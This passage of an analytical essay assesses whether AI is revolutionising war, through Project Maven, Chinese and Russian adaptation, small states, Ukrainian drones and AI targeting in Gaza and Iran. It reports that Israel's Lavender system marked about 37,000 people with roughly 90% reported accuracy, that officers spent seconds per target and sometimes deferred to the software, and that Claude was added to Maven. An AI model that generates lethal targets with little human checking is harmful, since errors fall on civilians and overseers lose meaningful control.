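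The last row is the most debatable because little is publicly known about what Maven achieves in war. In April 2026 the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance against Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026). A month later Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. He later gave the period as 38 days, or about 340 targets a day.

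A count of targets does not show how many were the right ones. On the first day of the war on Iran, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, mostly students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that investigators had found the United States responsible. Maven's part in the strike, if any, is unclear. The Department of War OIG independently assessed the programme in its *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, but the final report is classified.

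### The United States, China and Russia since 2020

In 2020 Raska judged that the United States led in technology and concepts but was relatively slow to change its organisations. Maven supports both parts of this judgement. Nearly nine years passed between Work's memo and Feinberg's, yet Maven's number of users doubled in well under a year once there was a war to fight. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a 2026 comparison published by the US Army War College, still finds American procurement too slow to keep up as China and Russia adapt.

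The American services have tried to speed up by working with more outsiders. Zoe Stanley-Lockman's *From closed to open systems*, published in the same journal issue as Raska's article, examines how. At least 21 companies worked on Maven at Scarlet Dragon, and nearly a quarter of the contractors that Probasco identified were less than ten years old. Several companies sometimes competed on the same task. Some started work without a contract or at a loss, which many start-ups could not afford.

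In 2020, Raska called China a "fast follower", always catching up, or at best an innovator in niches such as ballistic missiles that can hit aircraft carriers. Its arms industry lagged in engines, navigation systems and advanced materials, and suffered from corruption, bureaucratic fragmentation and a lack of real competition. China was trying to "leapfrog" these problems by absorbing foreign technology through methods ranging from joint research to hacking.

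China tried to draw on its civilian economy through military-civil fusion, which Raska's 2020 article calls civil-military integration. From 2003, officials encouraged arms makers to use commercial technology, much as in ordinary spin-on. In 2016, Xi Jinping made integration a national strategy that brought together state arms companies, universities, government agencies and private firms, and China set up a central commission for it the next year. The strategy was meant to help the economy as well as the armed forces.

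Military-civil fusion is associated with China but has parallels in the United States. *System on System Competition in Defense Innovation*, published by Marine Corps University, calls it a bedrock of China's competitive strategy, but also notes how intensively the Pentagon manages its own network of researchers and suppliers. At Scarlet Dragon, soldiers and commercial engineers developed a system side by side, which is closer to fusion than to buying a finished product. China's version is much broader, but a plan to integrate a whole economy does not guarantee that any particular army unit gets working software.

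Elsa Kania, in the same journal issue, writes that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) follows American developments closely and fears falling behind, but also sees AI as a chance to take the lead. On Raska's axes, this is emulation with an ambition to innovate. China's 2019 defence white paper said "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. In 2024 China dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had handled space and cyber operations, and divided its work among new forces, including one for information networks.

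China therefore shows two signs of implementation that are weak in Maven's case, doctrine and new formations. It lacks Maven's record of wartime use because the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. Its civilian AI models have nearly caught up with American ones, so "fast follower" is now too low a rating for that part of its technology. However, its arms industry still has its old problems. In 2024 the Communist Party expelled two former defence ministers for corruption, one of whom had run weapons procurement.

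In Raska's account, Russia responded to American technology in two ways. It relied on nuclear weapons, which could cancel out an opponent's conventional advantages at relatively low cost. It also pursued a narrower set of high-technology programmes, including AI, under an agency founded in 2012 as a counterpart to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Raska doubted that Russia could fund these programmes for long enough to turn them into usable weapons.

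Russia has continued the nuclear work that Raska described. In October 2025 Vladimir Putin announced a test of the nuclear-powered torpedo that Raska had called by its earlier name, Status-6. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* attributes Russia's progress with new technology to "battlefield iteration", meaning repeated changes under fire in Ukraine, and Russia set up a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2025. Raska's 2020 account concentrated on laboratories and long-term funding, and gave little sign that Russia would adapt quickly by this cheaper route.

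### Whether small states can keep up

Raska expects the effects of military AI to be uneven but broad. Bitzinger emphasises the unevenness and warns that the AI-RMA may turn out to be a "big boys' club". T. X. Hammes, a retired American marine colonel, argues by contrast that cheap drones, 3D printing and commercial AI will give small states, and even armed groups, abilities that only great powers used to have. Raska's PRISM article reproduces a diagram from Hammes's 2016 paper *Technologies Converge, Power Diffuses*.

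Maven supports Bitzinger's argument. One American command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and few countries have nearly that many satellites, drones and radars to connect. Even the Pentagon is short of computing power for it. Harper reported that, according to Mazol, the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres and wants Congress to pay for government-owned ones. This also limits Raska's second driver, since commercial AI does not come with the secure infrastructure an army needs.

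Hammes is more persuasive about weapons that need little of this, such as the cheap drones used in the war in Ukraine, because a small state may only need to inflict enough losses to deter an attack. Both forecasts can be right if cheap weapons spread widely while the systems that coordinate a whole war stay with a few rich countries.

Military AI also spreads through alliances. NATO allies already use the Maven Smart System, so a small member can benefit from it without building its own. Probasco notes that the system can restrict what each user sees according to role and security clearance. This makes sharing possible, but it also lets the United States decide how much to share, and allies remain dependent on the United States to supply the system.

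Raska's *Military Innovation in Small States* (2016) compared Singapore with Israel and South Korea. Singapore has since taken up AI in an organised way, and in 2022 it created the Digital and Intelligence Service as a fourth branch of its armed forces, beside the army, navy and air force. A new branch with its own careers is one of the clearest signs of implementation on Mahnken's list. Singapore has a strong reason to automate because a low birth rate is shrinking its pool of conscripts.

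Singapore is a poor test of whether small states in general can keep up. It is rich, spends heavily on defence and has capable research agencies, so its adoption capacity is high despite its size. A poorer country with the same population could buy the same drones and still lack the engineers to adapt them.

### What the framework cannot measure

Raska's framework sorts cases into steps but sets no thresholds between them. Maven, for example, has a budget, exercises and 100,000 users, but little visible doctrine. One analyst could call that implementation and another could call it a very large experiment, and the framework provides no way to settle the disagreement. It also assigns no weights to the signs, so a new headquarters might count for as much as a system that thousands of people use every day.

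Judging a country as a whole also hides differences within it. About 5,500 marines used Maven in the month before an August 2026 training summit, according to Terrill, or roughly 3% of the active Marine Corps. Many marines have no need for it, so a good measure of adoption would account for how many do.

The most serious gap in Raska's framework is that it has no measure of speed, although he claims that military AI is spreading much faster than earlier information technology did. To test the claim, someone would have to choose comparable innovations, such as precision-guided bombs and AI targeting software, and count how many armed forces had adopted each one after five or ten years. The framework also includes little on how innovations pass from one country to another. Of its nine steps, only emulation directly describes one armed force learning from another, and that step does not distinguish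 buying a system from copying it or receiving it from an ally.

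## Whether AI is revolutionising war: critics, rival models and evidence

Several critics think armed forces are adopting AI everywhere but still fighting much as they did before. Few respond to Raska by name. Most are arguing against the RMA idea in general, or against people who expect machines to take over the battlefield.

### Who is arguing with Raska

The closest to a direct reply to Raska is King's *Robot Wars* (2024), published in the same journal as Raska's article. King cites Raska in his first footnote and accepts that an AI-driven revolution seems close, but he disagrees with scholars who expect swarms of autonomous drones to dominate the battlefield. He thinks they overestimate what swarms can do, forget how much swarms depend on other weapons, and wrongly assume that autonomy will favour the attacker. His argument counts against the boldest version of Raska's third driver, in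 which machines do much of the fighting, but it does not challenge the roles of rivalry and commercial supply.

In a later book, *AI, Automation, and War*, King finds that armed forces have mostly used AI to process more data than people could, and he expects this to continue. A proponent of the AI-RMA could accept both points, because the Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex also depended on handling data quickly, and its theorists thought it revolutionary.

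Hunter and Bowen (2023), who do not mention Raska, argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that machine learning is inductive, while command requires abduction. Induction means generalising from past examples, and abduction means reasoning from incomplete evidence to the most plausible explanation. A commander who finds a bridge undefended has to work out why, perhaps in a situation unlike any earlier battle. Hunter and Bowen think no amount of data or computing power can turn induction into abduction.

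That argument concerned the "narrow" AI of 2023. The language models that the Pentagon has since added to Maven can suggest explanations for unfamiliar situations, so the limit looks less fundamental than it did. But there is little public evidence on whether their explanations are good enough to risk lives on.

### Gray's objection: the enemy adapts

Colin Gray expressed doubts about RMAs before his 2006 study. Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, returns to a 1996 article in which Gray argued that any advantage from information technology would be brief. He reasoned that enemies soon learn to counter whatever works in war, and that an army that relies on data is vulnerable to losing it. Gray also expected the technology to spread especially fast because commercial firms had pioneered much of it. Although he was writing about the third wave, this point is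 very close to Raska's second driver.

The war in Ukraine has provided plenty of evidence for Gray's view. Drones worked, so both sides jammed their radio links, and pilots then began steering some drones through long fibre-optic cables, which nobody can jam. In *What Military Revolution?*, Greenwood, a retired marine colonel, adds that armies can lose by committing to the wrong innovation. After the Second World War, the US Air Force concentrated on long-range nuclear bombing and neglected the skills it needed to support troops in Korea. Neither Greenwood nor Wirtz discusses Raska.

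The best reply is that adaptation shortens an advantage but does not return war to its earlier state. Tanks led to anti-tank guns and minefields, but armies did not go back to fighting as they had in 1914. Gray's own definition of an RMA, a radical change in the character or conduct of war, does not require anyone to keep the lead. Raska already expects rivals to cancel out each other's gains. The objection is therefore a strong one against promises of easy victory, but it does little to undermine the claim that AI will change war for everybody.

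Wirtz thinks the rise of drones is probably the next phase of the information RMA that Soviet theorists identified in the 1970s. If he is right, Raska's sixth wave is real but is part of the same revolution as the first five.

### "Not yet"

A second group of sceptics accepts the RMA framework but finds that AI has not met its conditions. One example is *How Will Emerging Technological Revolutions Including Artificial Intelligence and Robotic Autonomous Systems*, an article about how commanders direct armies. The Australian Army's research centre published it, but it is not an official Australian study and began as a student essay on a British staff course for majors.

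The essay treats most emerging technologies, including hypersonic missiles and quantum sensors, as evolutionary. It makes exceptions for AI and robotics because they could take over decisions that people have always made. Yet it finds that the uses of AI in Ukraine and Israel have been evolutionary so far, and that no revolution in military affairs has taken place. These judgements are compatible because the exception for AI is based on what the technology could do, rather than on how armies have used it so far.

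One of the essay's reasons for doubting that AI is revolutionising war is that it has not made existing capabilities obsolete. That test is too strict, because infantry and artillery remained useful after the tank and the atom bomb. The essay's better reason is that doctrine and organisation have not yet adapted to AI. Its example is the American bombers that flew over Germany by day without long-range escort fighters. The bombers were technically excellent but suffered terrible losses until the air force changed how it used them.

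Doicariu, who cites and supports Raska, has a good answer to the objection that change has been slow. He uses Richard Hundley's model of innovation, in which a technology leads to a device, then a system, then a concept for using it, and finally new doctrine and forces. An unsolved military problem drives the process, which can stall at any stage. On this model, a lack of new doctrine may only mean that the process is unfinished. A country with an urgent problem, such as Ukraine, should complete it faster.

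Doicariu is less convincing when he checks whether the conditions have been met. His evidence of doctrinal change includes Romania's 5G strategy and the European Union's AI regulation, but neither sets out how to fight, and the regulation exempts military systems. His examples of new organisations are an American envoy's office, a NATO advisory group, a NATO technology accelerator and a resilience centre, none of which is a combat unit. He concludes that AI will bring at least a new wave, if not a new RMA, and that the only unknown is when. He gives no date, so this prediction cannot be proved wrong. Global Security Review's *Signals of a New Revolution* similarly says that Maven may not yet be an RMA but "strongly signals one".

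### AI as the new electricity

The most developed rival to Raska's model drops the RMA framework. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue that theories of military innovation concentrate on narrow inventions such as aircraft carriers and do not account for the larger effects of general-purpose technologies, which have so many uses that they change whole economies. Their main example is electricity. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) had already described AI as more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon.

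Ding and Dafoe call the result a "general-purpose military transformation". Part of this transformation happens outside the armed forces. For example, electric power made factories more productive, so a country could produce more rifles and shells even though neither used electricity.

| | Raska's AI wave | General-purpose military transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Much faster than earlier information technology | Delayed, because organisations and industries take a long time to adjust |
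| Breadth | Wide, with most attention to command and combat | Wide, with many effects arriving indirectly through the economy |
| Who gains | Great powers first, with openings for capable small states | Countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology |

In both models, AI has broad military effects and civilian industry is important, but the models differ over who gains. Raska argues that a commercial market lets smaller countries buy technology they could not invent. Ding and Dafoe expect the advantage to go to countries with a deep industrial base in AI, which favours the United States and China and offers less to a small state that imports its AI models.

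The sharpest disagreement is over how fast AI is changing war, and the answer depends on what one measures. Maven's users doubled within months, as Raska would expect. But giving people software is much quicker than changing what an army does with it. Steckler (2026), a former army aviation officer, notes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that the US Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in June 2025. Steckler thinks that reorganising how the army fights will be harder still.

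If Ding and Dafoe are right, the public evidence also covers the wrong areas. Most of it concerns drones and targeting, where strikes can be counted, while AI's largest effects may come from repairs, supply and weapons factories. This makes their model hard to refute in 2026, since it predicts a delay before these effects appear.

### Ukraine: cheap drones and a little AI

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, made a case for continuity in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023. He argued that tank losses in Ukraine were comparable to those of the world wars, and that results still depended on how well each side used its forces. In his account, attackers broke through thin defences but not deep, well-prepared ones, with or without new technology. The argument extends his 2004 book, *Military Power*, which Greenwood cites for examples of inventions whose effects people overestimated,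 from dynamite to the atom bomb.

Some newer data support Biddle. Greenwood cites a study by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, which found that 60–80% of Ukraine's small first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets in 2024. A pilot steers such a drone using its camera feed, usually straight into the target. Greenwood also notes that neither side has managed a decisive breakthrough. According to Wirtz, reports from the front suggest that drones do better in a very traditional combination with artillery, which disrupts jammers and forces infantry to take cover.

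Other figures weaken Biddle's argument. Wirtz quotes the retired American general Mark Milley and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, who wrote in 2024 that drones had accounted for two-thirds of the Russian tanks destroyed in the war. This is a large change in what destroys tanks, but Biddle compares loss rates, and the figure does not show that armies are losing more tanks than they would have lost to missiles and mines. His case for continuity is therefore stronger for the results of the fighting than for the methods.

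Raska, by contrast, argues in RSIS's *How to Train a Drone Warrior, with Lessons from Ukraine* (2025) that Ukrainian innovation spreads from the bottom up, through small units that recruit gamers and software developers and change their tactics daily. A league table ranks the units, and the best get supplies first. One unit, Magyar's Birds, makes up less than 2% of Ukraine's forces but, by Raska's account, caused over a third of confirmed Russian casualties in recent months. Another, the Nemesis Regiment, reportedly destroyed 1,000 targets and damaged 5,500 in just over 11,000 sorties.

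That is about six targets for every ten sorties, far better than the RUSI study would suggest for an ordinary drone team. Nemesis may be very good, but units that compete for supplies also have a reason to overcount. And a unit that gets supplies first will do better partly because it has more drones.

Raska contrasts this creativity with Russia's reliance on mass production. His own example weakens the contrast, because a volunteer-run group developed Russia's first fibre-optic drone before the army used such drones in large numbers. Russia seems to have innovated from below too, then scaled up faster.

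Very little of this drone warfare depends on AI. Steckler reports that Russia and Ukraine each produce millions of unmanned systems a year, and that most of the small drones are limited by their pilots' skill. Their strengths are low price, large numbers and agility. AI can let a drone finish its attack after losing its radio link, but a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable doesn't need a radio link. Both armies have bought a great many of these cables.

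AI does help drones in the last stretch of a flight. Steckler cites a March 2025 study from the think tank CSIS, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, though the strikes remained imprecise. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $300. If adding such a module to a $500 drone produced the whole gain, each dollar would buy roughly two to five times as many arrivals, but a drone that reaches its target does not necessarily destroy it.

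In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia and attacked bombers at their bases, an operation it called Spiderweb. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that the attack destroyed at least 13 planes and that, according to Ukraine's security service, AI took over when drones lost contact with their pilots. Wirtz gives more credit to ingenuity and daring than to AI, which seems right, since Ukraine first had to get the drones to the airfields.

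King's scepticism about swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another, has held up well so far. Swarms have appeared in Ukraine, but they are small and a person still directs them. In January 2026 the chief executive of The Fourth Law, which sells AI for drones, called the state of swarming "overstated", though he had little reason to play it down.

### Gaza and Iran: AI in targeting

AI has mattered more in choosing targets. GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research group, reports that Israel's Habsora system generated up to 100 targets a day in Gaza, where human analysts used to find about 50 a year. On those figures the rate rose about 730-fold, but the comparison doesn't account for differences in how important the targets were or how well they were checked. GRIP adds that the destruction might have been the same without AI, given the scale of Israel's retaliation.

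A second system, Lavender, identified people. The Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call described it in April 2024, citing intelligence officers. Informed Comment (2024) quotes one who spent 20 seconds on each target and felt he had "zero added value as a human". A manual check of several hundred names reportedly found the system 90% accurate. If that rate held for all 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked, about 3,700 were marked in error.

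The Israeli army denies this account and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Outside analysts changed their minds after the Lavender reports. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* had doubted that Habsora was as sophisticated or autonomous as early reports implied, but its later *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded that Israel had used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy. *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza May Be Setting a New Warfare Norm* (Serhan, 2024) also reports that officers sometimes deferred to the software.

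In RSIS's *Israeli Forces Display Power of AI, but it is a Double-edged Sword* (2024), Raska credited AI in Israel's air defences with helping to stop more than 300 Iranian drones and missiles on 13 April 2024, though American, British, French and Jordanian aircraft also took part. He treated the Lavender reports as allegations and warned about bias, weak oversight and accountability. Software is easier to trust to intercept missiles than to identify people, and this also applies to his Super-OODA loop.

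In 2026 the United States used AI targeting on a larger scale. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets American forces could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude to Maven raised it to 5,000. But early in the war with Iran, American forces struck only about 340 targets a day. If the official's figure is right, finding targets no longer limited the number of strikes. The limit was probably aircraft, munitions or human approval.

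Steckler finds that faster strikes have led neither to strategic success nor to a new American way of fighting. He compares counting targets to counting sorties and bombs in Vietnam, which was a poor measure of progress. Gray made the same argument, although the software is now much better. Claude was also reportedly used in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but nobody has publicly explained what it did, so the raid is poor evidence for or against an AI revolution in war.

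### Krepinevich's four elements in late 2026

Daniels (2022), in *The AI “Revolution in Military Affairs”*, provides a baseline by applying Krepinevich's four elements to the United States and China. He found that technology was changing rapidly but unevenly, military systems were still immature, and operations and organisation had hardly changed.

The technology has advanced since then. Software can now pick out vehicles in video, guide a drone through jamming and help staff officers work through intelligence, but its reliability in combat is still in dispute. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that run on small portable devices perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions, and enemies try to fool them with decoys and smoke.

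The second element, building the technology into military systems, has changed the most. Daniels could cite mainly new programmes. By late 2026, Maven was in use throughout the American commands, Israel had used AI targeting in war, and Ukraine was buying guidance modules for cheap drones. The remaining argument is over how much AI adds to what the sensors, drones and bombs would have achieved without it.

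Operational innovation is the most disputed element. Targeting is faster, but the American case is mostly an old kind of air campaign at a higher tempo. Ukrainian drone units have developed tactics that no army used in 2021, though these would mostly still work without AI. The Pentagon's Replicator programme set out to field large numbers of drones quickly but gave units no new doctrine for using them. Steckler also describes a warship captain who delayed installing an AI update during the 2024 fighting with Yemen's Houthis because he was unsure about relying on it in combat, a sensible decision without doctrine or training.

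Militaries have created more new units than Daniels found. Israel has a Digital Transformation Administration and an experimental unit, the 888 "Refaim", that tests AI-driven methods of combat. Ukraine has drone regiments. It is much less clear that AI is the reason for these changes. Nearly all of Ukraine's drones have pilots, and it would want drone regiments even if all of them did. Most of the American reforms add specialists to existing formations.

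Krepinevich also expected a revolution to bring a dramatic gain in military capability, often tenfold or more. The 50-fold rise in American target processing is well above that threshold, but processing more targets does not necessarily mean winning. The gain from AI guidance for Ukrainian drones is smaller, with three and a half to eight times as many reaching their targets. Nobody has published a similar figure comparing a whole armed force with and without AI against an enemy that is also adapting.
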